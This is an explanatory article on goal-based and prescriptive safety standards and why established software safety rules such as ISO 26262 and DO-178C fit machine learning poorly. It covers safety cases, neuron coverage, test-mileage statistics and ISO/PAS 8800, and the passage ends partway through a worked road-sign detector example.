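# Goal-based and prescriptive standards for machine learning safety

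## What do goal-based and prescriptive standards ask a developer to do?

A safety standard sets out what the maker or operator of a hazardous product must do before others accept the product as safe. A prescriptive standard specifies the measures, techniques or tests a developer must apply. A goal-based standard specifies a safety outcome and lets the developer choose the method, but requires the developer to justify with argument and evidence that the product achieves that outcome. Many standards mix the two approaches. The choice matters for products that contain machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from patterns a computer extracts from data rather than from rules a programmer writes. Such software now helps to drive cars, monitor railway tracks and analyse medical scans, and engineers do not yet agree on which methods make it safe.

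*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference between prescriptive and goal-based rules with a cliff. The prescriptive rule tells the landowner to install a rail one metre high along the edge. An inspector can check compliance by measuring the rail, and the landowner has still complied if a child climbs through it. The goal-based rule is "People shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff". Under this rule the landowner may build a wall, move the path inland or close the site, but has to show that the chosen solution works, and the inspector has to be able to judge whether it does.

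How prescriptive a rule is does not determine whether it is binding. A law or regulation is a binding command from a government body. A standard is a document agreed on by an industry or professional body, and it usually binds a developer only where a law, regulator or contract requires compliance. Guidance is advice on how to comply, and a developer may use other methods. A law can therefore set a goal while guidance describes detailed methods for meeting it.

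### Why British regulators turned against prescription

Much of the case for goals comes from two British inquiries. Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, led a committee on workplace safety that reported in 1972, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work. According to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), the committee found "too much law of the wrong type", with nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules beneath them. A new regulation took five years on average to go from first draft to adoption, and one took fifteen. Robens also thought the volume of rules did harm, because people had come to see safety as "a matter of detailed rules imposed by external agencies" and so left it to the agencies. The committee wanted to return the primary responsibility for safety to those who create the risks and those who work with them.

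According to the committee, five in six of the accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act involved no breach of a specific regulation. Robens took this as a sign that the rules missed the real causes, but we would also expect it if the rules worked well on the hazards they covered and left only the others to cause accidents. At the time, the Trades Union Congress opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, and asked for more inspectors and higher fines. Chris Sirrs, whose study of the committee's papers Ashton quotes, concluded that the committee quickly dismissed the request for more enforcement.

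Explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in July 1988, and Lord Cullen led the inquiry that followed. Vielvoye (1990) reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that Cullen criticized the offshore rules for imposing solutions instead of objectives, lagging behind the technology, and creating a danger that compliance would take precedence over wider safety. Cullen proposed that each operator submit a safety case, a documented demonstration that its installation and its management of safety were adequate. According to the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, the resulting regulations date from November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993.

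Cullen still thought some areas needed detailed prescriptive measures, and his recommendations include lifeboat places for 150% of the crew and smoke hoods that last at least ten minutes. He was also scathing about enforcement. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988 and missed deficiencies that he called clear cut. He attributed this partly to understaffing and poor guidance. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the regulatory failure came from the form of the rules and how much from poor inspection.

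Penny and colleagues summarise the two reports as a few objections to prescriptive rules. If a company carries out every mandated action and an accident still happens, whoever wrote the rules gets the blame, although the law holds the company responsible. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, so they fit new designs badly, and they keep requiring the best practice of the year they were written. The paper adds that detailed national rules can obstruct trade and raise costs. Its central premise is that the innovator, not the regulator, is best placed to ensure that a new design is safe. This is plausible when the innovator knows how to establish safety, but making the innovator responsible does not provide that knowledge when nobody has it.

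### Four designs behind two labels

The terms "goal-based" and "prescriptive" conflate two questions about a rule. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a US study of safety regulation in high-hazard industries, separates them. The first is whether the rule commands a means (an action) or an end (a result). The second is whether the rule targets a single contributor to the harm ("micro" in the study's terms) or the whole problem ("macro"). The possible answers combine to give four regulatory designs.

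| Design | What the rule commands | Example | Labels in common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | A specific action against one cause of harm | Install a particular type of valve | Prescriptive regulation, design standard |
| Micro-ends | A specified result for one cause of harm | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time | Performance-based regulation |
| Macro-means | A process for managing the whole risk | Analyse the risks and run a safety management programme | Safety case, goal-based, management-based or performance-based regulation |
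| Macro-ends | Avoidance of the final harm | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | General duty, liability |

Each design has a typical weakness. An inspector can easily check for a valve, but the valve is only indirectly connected to the accident that the rule exists to prevent, and the firm has to fit it even if a better option appears. A rule that requires a result gives the firm more freedom, but it works only if someone can measure that result reliably and at a reasonable cost. Macro-means rules suit cases where outcomes are hard to measure, but the regulator needs enough expertise to judge a different plan from every firm, and small firms may have to hire people to write theirs. Macro-ends rules target the harm directly and rely largely on penalties after it occurs. Firms may discount those penalties because they do not expect an accident or because bankruptcy would cap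 what they pay.

The National Academies study places safety case regulation under means because firms can be punished for failing to study the operation, identify the risks, write a plan and keep it current. Regulations of this type set no limit on the level of risk, and a firm cannot replace the analysis with another activity it prefers. In the study's words, they "literally tell firms how to manage themselves", which is prescription in the ordinary sense. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* describes the same family as rules that direct organisations to plan towards public goals while leaving them flexible about how to reach those goals.

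The cliff rule alone belongs under macro-ends, since the landowner breaks it only when somebody falls. Goal-based regulation as Penny and colleagues practise it adds a duty to convince the regulator beforehand, with evidence, that the risks are tolerable. They say explicitly that producing a safe system is not enough. A goal-based standard thus sets an end and requires a justification, which the regulator can examine before anyone gets hurt.

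"Performance-based" is the most misleading of the labels because it appears in two rows of the table. People use it both for a rule that an electrical part must pass a shock test and for a rule that a firm must carry out a risk analysis. Only the shock test has a pass mark, so a firm can complete its risk analysis diligently and still run a dangerous plant. Deighton-Smith's *Process and performance-based regulation* avoids the confusion by using "performance-based" only for required outputs and calling mandatory risk assessment "process-based". It is safer to judge a new machine learning standard by what it requires than by which of these names it carries.

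### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Regulatory Article 3132*, a British military rule on air traffic equipment, also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010), written for companies that buy off-the-shelf equipment, defines the standard terms for the parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion, an argument is the reasoning that supports it, and evidence is an object, such as a test record, that establishes a fact without further inference. If a reader has to infer something from a document before it supports the point, that inference is itself a claim and needs its own argument.

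Here is a small tree built on a sample requirement from that guidance. It concerns a radar data processor, the computer that works out aircraft positions from radar signals.

- Claim: the probability that the processor reports a position wrong by more than 2 but less than 10 nautical miles is at most 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.
  - Argument: testers can see this error at the processor's output and can feed in data that would provoke it, so a long enough run on realistic traffic will show how often it occurs.
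    - Evidence: the log of the run, which contains no such error.
    - Evidence: a comparison of the test traffic with traffic recorded at the site.

The testers can calculate how long to run the test if they assume that errors arrive independently at a constant average rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ, the testers need that chance to be 5% or less, so T must be at least about 3/λ. For the radar processor this is about 5,000 hours, or seven months, without a single such error. If the test traffic was unrealistic, even seven months of clean logs prove very little. Setting the argument out as a tree shows a reviewer that the claim depends on realistic test traffic.

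No developer can produce this depth of evidence for every function, so safety engineers assign each function an integrity level based on the risk it must control. The level determines how demanding the required measures are. General industry and rail use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, following the international standard IEC 61508, and carmakers use automotive levels (ASIL) A to D. Aircraft software has its own scale, and DASA, the Australian defence aviation safety authority, explains that a higher level brings more certification objectives. In its air traffic guidance, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, describes software levels as an explicit link between how critical the software is and how rigorous the assurance must be.

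### SW01: a goal-based rule in full

SW01, the British rule for software in ground-based air traffic services, shows how these parts fit together. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, made it mandatory in December 2002. It is part of a larger document that the regulator still maintains, most recently through *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026). Penny and Eaton worked for the regulator, and their two co-authors worked for Adelard, a consultancy that helped draft the rule, so their description of SW01 is an insiders' account.

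The prime objective is to reduce the risks of deploying the software to a tolerable level. (The 2001 draft also demanded that risks be as low as reasonably practicable, words that are missing from the objective in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019).) To show that it has met the objective, the company running the service must have arguments and evidence for five things:

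- The safety requirements for the software are the right ones and are sufficient.
- The software satisfies them.
- Each requirement can be traced to the level of design at which the company demonstrates that it is satisfied.
- Other software in the system does not interfere with the safety functions.
- All the evidence comes from a known version of the software with known configuration data.

The rule does not require a particular programming language, test method or development process. Compliance with an outside standard such as IEC 61508 counts as useful evidence, but Penny and colleagues expect the company will usually have to supplement it. They describe a shift from documenting how hard people tried to showing how the product behaves.

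SW01 distinguishes direct evidence, which bears on the claim itself, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is trustworthy. In the radar tree, the test log is direct evidence and the traffic comparison is backing evidence. Both kinds of evidence can come from testing, service experience or design analysis.

How much evidence the regulator expects depends on an assurance evidence level from 1 to 5. The company first sets the level by the worst credible consequence of the software failing to meet a requirement, from level 5 for an accident and level 4 for a serious incident down to level 1 for no immediate effect on safety. It then lowers the level if there are other defences. If a separate, redundant channel meets the same requirement independently, the level drops by two, so a function whose failure could end in an accident needs only level 3 evidence. For the timing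 of the software, the Civil Aviation Authority recommends proof of correctness at level 5, while at level 3 it looks for analysis and testing showing that the developer took all practicable measures against timing anomalies. For basic functions at levels 1 and 2, testing can be enough.

Assurance evidence levels resemble safety integrity levels (SILs), but Penny and colleagues warn against confusing them. Developers use a SIL to pick suitable engineering practices, and an assurance evidence level to find out what the regulator needs to see before it can be confident enough to approve the system.

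At the higher levels the regulator also expects a second, independent argument with direct and backing evidence of its own. One reason is that a single source of evidence can, in the paper's phrase, "run out of steam". Testing, for example, is convincing only when the required time between failures is less than about 100,000 hours. By the formula above, demonstrating a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours with 95% confidence takes some 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on a single machine. The other reason is that the deeper an argument goes, the easier it is to miss something, and a second argument may reveal what was missed.

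### What happened when companies had to argue

The 2001 paper predicted that developers would have difficulty with goal-based standards. Parts of the UK defence standards had already been goal-based for several years, and some contractors struggled to produce reasonable arguments. Safety expertise was scarce, and firms brought in safety staff to justify a system after others had designed it, when it was too late to choose a design that would be easier to argue for. Evidence was often missing because nobody had recorded operating hours or planned tests around the safety goals. The authors expected that a full change of culture could take several years, and hoped that shared examples, training, software tools and reusable arguments would speed it up. They also wanted the required rigour to reflect things like novel technology and long chains of subcontractors, but could not find an acceptable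 way to write this into the rule.

Their worries proved justified. In its 2010 guidance, the Civil Aviation Authority reported that everyone agreed with the principles of SW01, but that the companies bound by it were "unclear how to address the objectives". So for simple off-the-shelf equipment such as modems and network switches, the regulator wrote template arguments that companies could paste into their submissions. It also supplied scoring tables. A company using them had to collect at least 100 "assurance points" for integrity and another 100 for function, using only the kinds of evidence the tables allowed.

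Companies could still argue in some other way, but those without safety specialists were in effect following a checklist again. European law had a similar effect, because a company that wanted to use SW01 to comply fully with a 2008 EU regulation had to make SW01's optional guidance compulsory in its own procedures. The difficulty is not limited to aviation. *Reclaiming health*, a review of British health and safety law, found overwhelming support for duties that apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", but also found that many small businesses could not work out what the phrase required of them.

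The templates made sense for a modem because engineers broadly agree on what a modem test shows, and a regulator can put that agreement into a table. Machine learning lacks such agreement, so it is much less clear what a table should contain.

### Machine learning terms

A pedestrian detector decides whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. It relies on a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Developers gather training data, which consists of images that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A detector could do very well on these images by memorising them, so developers hold back a separate set, the test data, and measure errors on that. Generalisation is the ability to do well on new examples that were not used in training.

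The arithmetic used for the radar processor also applies to the detector. If the detector makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen test images, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 images without an error support a claim of less than one error in a thousand. But this holds only for images from the same population as the test set. When the car meets snow, an unfamiliar kind of scooter or a camera from a different supplier, the images may come from another population. Engineers call this change distribution shift, and if it happens, the 3/n bound is no longer guaranteed. In SW01's terms, the developer still has the direct evidence but has lost the backing for it.

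Developers of automated vehicles limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is designed to work. A shuttle bus might have a domain of dry urban roads, in daylight, below 40 km/h. The domain supplies the "given environment" that a safety case needs, and testers use it to decide what sort of images to collect. It cannot rule out distribution shift, because two dry urban streets in daylight can still differ in a way that affects the detector and that nobody thought to specify.

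## Why do established software safety rules not fit machine learning?

Most software safety standards predate the wide use of machine learning and were designed for code that programmers write line by line to meet a specification. The best known are IEC 61508 for industry in general, ISO 26262 for cars, EN 50128 and its successor EN 50716 for rail, and DO-178C for aircraft. They all start from broad safety aims but translate them into lists of techniques and checks for programmers to follow. Many of these items are meaningless for a trained network, and a network can satisfy some of the others so easily that passing provides almost no information about its safety.

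### How a hazard leads to a technique table

ISO 26262 starts with the whole vehicle. Engineers list hazardous events, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and rate each one by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in that situation and how easily the driver could still prevent harm. The ratings give an integrity level from ASIL A to ASIL D, or "QM" when ordinary quality management is enough. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explain that a hazard's level also applies to the safety goal that addresses it and to every requirement derived from that goal.

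Programmers working on an ASIL D requirement then consult the ASIL D column of the tables in Part 6, the software part of the standard. The 2011 edition lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. In the tables, "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

| Technique | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
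| Graceful degradation (keep a reduced service running after a fault) | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |

Salay and colleagues reproduce the entries for degradation and redundancy, and Qt, which sells testing tools, gives the grades for branch coverage. The tables in the rail standard EN 50128 work the same way, recommending branch coverage at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommending it at SIL 3 and 4.

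Branch coverage is the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests have exercised. The entry is based on the assumptions that the program's behaviour is visible in its branches and that somebody had a reason for writing each one. If so, a branch that no test reaches means either a test is missing or the program contains code nobody asked for. The grade rises with the risk because both problems are worth finding.

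According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence at any level above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. The designer of a pressure valve can follow that advice, but it doesn't help the designer of a pedestrian detector, who has no conventional program to use instead.

### The principles that the tables serve

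A technique table is a means to something else, and Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, set out what that is. They argue that the main standards share four principles plus one that cuts across the others, hence "4+1":

1. The software safety requirements address the ways in which the software could contribute to hazards in the system.
2. The requirements keep their intent as designers break them down into more detailed ones.
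3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Developers identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that no requirement mentions.
5. (The "+1".) The confidence that developers establish in the other four matches the software's contribution to risk.

A Lufthansa Airbus accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 illustrates the second principle. The designers soundly required that the spoilers and thrust reversers work only on the ground. For the spoilers, the detailed design defined "on the ground" as either more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. For the reversers, it used the weight condition alone. The aircraft landed in heavy rain, banked to one side, so only one gear carried weight, and its wheel skidded on the water without reaching 72 knots. The software held back the spoilers and reversers, as its detailed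 requirements specified. The aircraft ran off the runway, and two people died.

A Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005 illustrates the fourth. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software correctly ignored it. But a restart wiped the record of the fault, and when the backup failed too, the software started using the broken accelerometer again. The pilot had to disengage the autopilot to return safely. This behaviour came from a design decision, not a requirement. Nobody had anticipated the side effect, though someone studying the design could have found it.

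Hawkins and colleagues think the standards are good at ensuring that software meets its requirements and worst at finding hazardous behavior that the requirements don't ask for, since none of them puts much weight on hazard analysis of the software itself. So even for ordinary code, the standards were already weak on this second principle, which is the hardest to satisfy with a trained network.

### Traceability and verification

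*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) reviews the aviation standards objective by objective and finds mismatches with machine learning in traceability, coverage and verification.

Traceability means that a reviewer can follow links in both directions between requirements, code and tests. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that these links let a developer justify every line of onboard code by a requirement. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no engineer can say which requirement any one of several million weights implements.

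Part of the trouble is that some requirements can't be specified completely. Developers can trace "identify pedestrians" back to a hazard and specify carefully what images to collect, but nobody has a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Similarly, Vidot and colleagues point out that nobody can describe how a runway looks in every light and weather. Salay and colleagues suggest using partial specifications where they exist. For example, if every pedestrian is under nine feet tall, the software can discard taller detections. Such rules catch some errors, but the software must still learn most of the task from examples.

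*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes a possible fix in which developers would divide the operational design domain into many very small domains, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. A reviewer could then check that a given situation appears in the data and that the network handles it. Explanation methods might also identify which parts of the network contribute to which requirement. This would narrow the gap, but it would give no assurance about situations that the list of domains leaves out.

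To verify software under DO-178C, reviewers check that the detailed ("low-level") requirements are accurate and consistent. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as a set of such requirements, because programmers can code directly from its arithmetic. But a human reviewer cannot find a contradiction by reading millions of weights. Developers can run the network on test data instead, and DO-331, a supplement on model-based development, allows them to count this towards most of the verification objectives for low-level requirements. But they must then verify that the test data are correct and complete. For images of the open world, showing completeness is about as hard as writing the missing specification.

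### Why one image covers the whole program

The coverage problem takes an example. Here is a conventional emergency braking routine:

- If the car is moving and the gap ahead is shorter than the stopping distance, brake.
- Otherwise, if the radar reports a fault, warn the driver.
- Otherwise, do nothing.

A tester needs at least three runs to see all three outcomes, and a program with 20 independent yes/no decisions has 2²⁰ (over a million) routes through it. Suppose a programmer left in a line that releases the brakes above 200 km/h. The requirements would not have led anyone to write a test for it, so the coverage report would show a branch that never ran, and someone would investigate.

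A neural network runs differently. In a common design, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights w, adds a constant b, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The program is little more than a loop that calculates a weighted sum for each neuron and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. Any image makes the loop run to the end. The first image will also run both branches, because among thousands of neurons some sums will be positive and others negative. The coverage report is therefore the same even if training has produced a weight of −0.8 where +0.8 would have let the detector recognise people in wheelchairs.

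*DeepXplore*, a 2017 paper on testing neural networks that Dmitriev and colleagues quote, confirmed this by experiment. A single random input could reach 100% code coverage, and the paper's main comparison reported 100% for every network after ten random inputs. A developer can therefore quickly meet the "++" for branch coverage without learning whether the detector works.

### Neuron coverage as a replacement

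*DeepXplore* also introduced the obvious substitute, which counts neurons instead of branches. A neuron is covered once its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed t on some test ÷ all neurons

The ten inputs that ran all the code never covered more than 34% of the neurons, so testers can still raise their score on the new measure after they have run every line. Researchers soon produced variants. One divides each neuron's output range into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach, and another counts outputs outside the normal range. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists more than a dozen successors published up to 2024.

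A coverage measure used in a safety standard should give higher scores to test sets that are better at finding faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested this on many subsets of test inputs. The researchers computed several coverage scores for each subset, counted the faults it revealed, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two, which measures how well their rankings agree. They concluded that coverage metrics are "not a good indicator of fault detection". One of the measures showed no significant correlation with faults on any dataset or model.

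Yan and colleagues found that searching for test inputs that raise coverage uncovers fewer defects than gradient-based search, which uses the network's derivatives to work out which small change to an input will do the most damage. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and also found coverage less effective. But they also found that retraining a network on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects found by the coverage-driven search. The two methods seem to expose different weaknesses, so coverage may still be worth using as a source of extra tests.

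There is also some positive evidence. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a significant positive correlation, in every model, between the share of failed tests and the coverage of "critical pathways", or selected chains of neurons. But the method is meant to locate the part of a network responsible for failures, and a measure that helps engineers diagnose known failures is not necessarily a good guide to when they can safely stop looking for new ones.

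In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a more sophisticated measure, NLC, which uses the variance of neuron outputs and the correlations between them, with no threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* why it makes a poor pass mark. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing can reduce the score. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the small outputs come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5, but if the large ones come first, it stays at 100. In experiments on real networks, changing only the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so no score shows that testing is complete.

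The most recent evaluation, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), applied seven coverage criteria to five language models on four tasks. Inputs that cause errors and inputs with only random noise differed by 0.32% in how much they raised coverage, which suggests that coverage rises because an input is new, whether or not the network gets it wrong. The criteria were better at measuring variety, tracking the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to steer test generation produced slightly more inputs that fool the model (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%). The evaluation covered language models, not camera systems, but the result agrees with earlier work on image networks. A standard could reasonably suggest neuron coverage as a check that a test set is varied, but it has no good grounds for a rule such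 as "95% neuron coverage at ASIL D".

### Why a test pass mark cannot fill the gap

If nobody can inspect the inside of the network, a standard might set a pass mark for the outside and require the car to drive a certain distance without a collision. The calculation that gave the radar processor its seven months of testing works here too, with kilometres in place of hours. If a car has a collision in any given kilometre with probability p, independently of the others, 95% confidence requires that its chance of completing n kilometres without one is at most 5%:

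(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1/20

For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

Suppose the target is one collision per 3.85 million km, a rate of p per km. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, a car has to drive ln(20)/p, or about 11.5 million km, without a collision. If one collision occurs on the way, the required distance rises to about 4.74/p, or 18 million km.

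A car that is safer than the target can also fail the test. A car twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of finishing the 11.5 million km without a collision, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs either a far safer car or a much longer test.

Rarer harms require more test driving. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) reports 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion km driven on German motorways in 2019, or one per 12.7 million km. At that rate, the same rule requires 38 million km of test driving. For deaths, *Certified Control* (2021) cites a requirement of 275 million miles (about 440 million km) to show that a car does better than American drivers.

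In December 2025 the safety researcher Peter Ladkin still defended the view that nobody can demonstrate the safety of automated cars this way now or in the near future (Ladkin, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list thread). This looks too pessimistic for ordinary collisions. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* reports that Waymo's driverless cars had driven more than 354 million km by the end of March 2026, about thirty times the 11.5 million. That is still less than the distance needed for deaths. More importantly, Waymo drove that distance carrying passengers on public roads, and a standard has to help someone decide whether to allow such driving before it begins.

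The count is also valid only if the car stays the same. *Certified Control* states that the statistical evidence loses its validity "as soon as changes are made to the code". A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 300 km a day, needs more than a year to cover 11.5 million km, so a developer who releases an update every three months would never complete the test. New cameras or a new city can also restart the count, because the earlier kilometres were driven under different conditions.

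With conventional software, traceability eases the mileage problem. An engineer can often show that an edit affects only the dashboard display, and so keep the existing evidence for the brakes. Retraining, however, can change every weight in a neural network. Salay and colleagues note that even training again on the same data can give a different result, and that two networks that behave alike may have very different structures. The developer then can't point to a part that stayed the same, so the traceability problem makes the mileage problem worse.

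Some safety researchers would not discard all the old evidence. A contributor to the same mailing list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that it is normally wrong to assume the system never changes, but values the calculation because it exposes claims that would be too optimistic even in ideal conditions. The contributor and colleagues instead ask how far driving increases the confidence that a developer already had from careful design. This is more realistic, since no developer starts from ignorance. But the answer depends on how well the developer can justify that earlier confidence, and a pass mark was supposed to remove the need for that justification.

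### What still works

Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 unit-level techniques in ISO 26262 and judged that about 40% do not apply to machine learning. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network. The rest apply directly or with some adaptation. Testers can still try inputs at the edge of the permitted range without knowing how the component works inside, and they can inject faults by cutting connections or changing weights at random. However, the highly recommended techniques that apply directly are mostly for the lower ASILs.

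Conventional software safety rules still apply to the computer that runs the network. Dmitriev and colleagues apply DO-178C unchanged to the operating system, the drivers and all other ordinary code around the learned component. Thomas and Conrad likewise expect developers to trace and verify the requirements for the computing platform and the algorithm by conventional methods. These methods can establish that the processor multiplies the right numbers and delivers the answer on time, but not that the network outputs "pedestrian" when it should.

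Established software safety rules may be enough for functions of low criticality. DO-178C grades software from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network that stops learning before it enters service can meet every objective at level D. This is possible because level D does not require developers to trace or verify low-level requirements, so they do not have to examine the network's internal workings. The higher levels include those objectives, which do not fit neural networks well.

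The rules that still apply also protect less when more of the system is learned. If a network only detects pedestrians and ordinary code decides when to brake, engineers can apply the established techniques to the braking decision and limit what the network can make the vehicle do. If one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, hardly any ordinary code is left to check. For this reason, Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging such end-to-end designs under ISO 26262.

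Configuration control means recording which version of everything is in use and who changed it. It applies to machine learning at every level of criticality. Dmitriev and colleagues call its objectives "technology-agnostic", though very large datasets may need special care. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, extends the practice to data, learning algorithms, AI tools and third-party code as well as hardware and software. Without such records, a developer cannot tell which network was in use for which of the 11.5 million kilometres.

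## What argument does ISO/PAS 8800 require for AI in road vehicles?

ISO 26262 gives a carmaker few usable checks for a trained network. To help fill that gap, a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, or ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It requires each developer to write an assurance argument for its own project, linking the evidence to the claim that the AI is safe enough. It sets no detailed safety requirements for AI because, according to the committee, AI has so many uses and changes so fast that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures.

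PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish with less agreement than a full International Standard needs. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle and gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't give details of any particular method, such as deep neural networks.

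### Faults and performance shortfalls

A car might fail to brake for a pedestrian because a camera cable broke, or because low sun washed out the image and a working neural network missed the pedestrian. ISO 26262 covers failures like the broken cable. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards like the low sun, where a system has no fault but does not perform well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI.

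Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* why ISO 26262 is not enough by itself. Under that standard, developers take the specification of the car's behaviour as given and look for deviations from it, so if nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction. Developers are also expected to fix every error they find. But if the requirement is to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with a position error of at most one metre, enough testing will always turn up a case that violates it. Developers can make such cases rarer but can't eliminate them.

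ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can also lead to different conclusions about whether a component matters for safety. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give an example from Qualcomm, the chipmaker they work for. A car offers hands-off driving on motorways only, and an AI component mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway. Under ISO 26262, the engineers rated this hazard "QM", meaning it gets no integrity level, because the situation is uncommon and the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 does not consider how common the situation is at this step. The engineers had to assess the residual risk because the harm could be severe and the driver might not prevent it. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that developers should apply ISO/PAS 8800 to such a component even though it has no integrity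 level.

### What is mandatory and what is open

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement that a developer must meet to claim conformity. The table gives the main requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 at each stage and the decisions left to the developer.

| Stage | What the developer must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Trace each one to a vehicle requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a cause of failure, and justify it | The metric and the threshold |
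| Design | Justify the choice of AI technology and argue that the safety measures work | Which technology and which measures |
| Data | Define a life cycle for the datasets, analyse them for gaps, and link data requirements to safety requirements | How much data, and from where |
| Verification | Test the components and the integrated system, with a pass/fail criterion for every component test | The pass mark |
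| Operation | Monitor the system and approve it again after any modification | How much retesting a modification needs |

Most of the recommendations are in eight informative annexes, meaning that following them is optional. The annexes include an example argument, a comparison of ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning, a catalogue of design measures and a list of common performance metrics.

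ISO/PAS 8800 retains some prescriptive requirements. For hardware faults and ordinary programming errors, the developer must still meet ISO 26262, so that standard's technique tables still apply to the code around the network. ISO/PAS 8800 also lists methods from ISO 26262 for testing the AI, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range, but requires only an "appropriate combination" of them. Most of the other obligations are to define, analyse, trace and justify. The National Academies' scheme classes these as means rather than ends, because a developer can breach them without anyone getting hurt.

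This limits what a certificate of conformity can show. An assessor can confirm that the developer has produced the required analyses and supported its argument with evidence, but can't use ISO/PAS 8800 to certify that a car stays below a particular accident rate, because the document doesn't set one. A certificate that covers only a company's development process shows even less, since the assessor may not have examined any particular detector.

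### From missed stop signs to a threshold

BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example that follows a road-sign detector through most of this life cycle. Its author, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, starts with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, and then consider how many signs it will meet, how many video frames show each sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. The result is three safety requirements for the detector:

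- It detects a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it correctly reports none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

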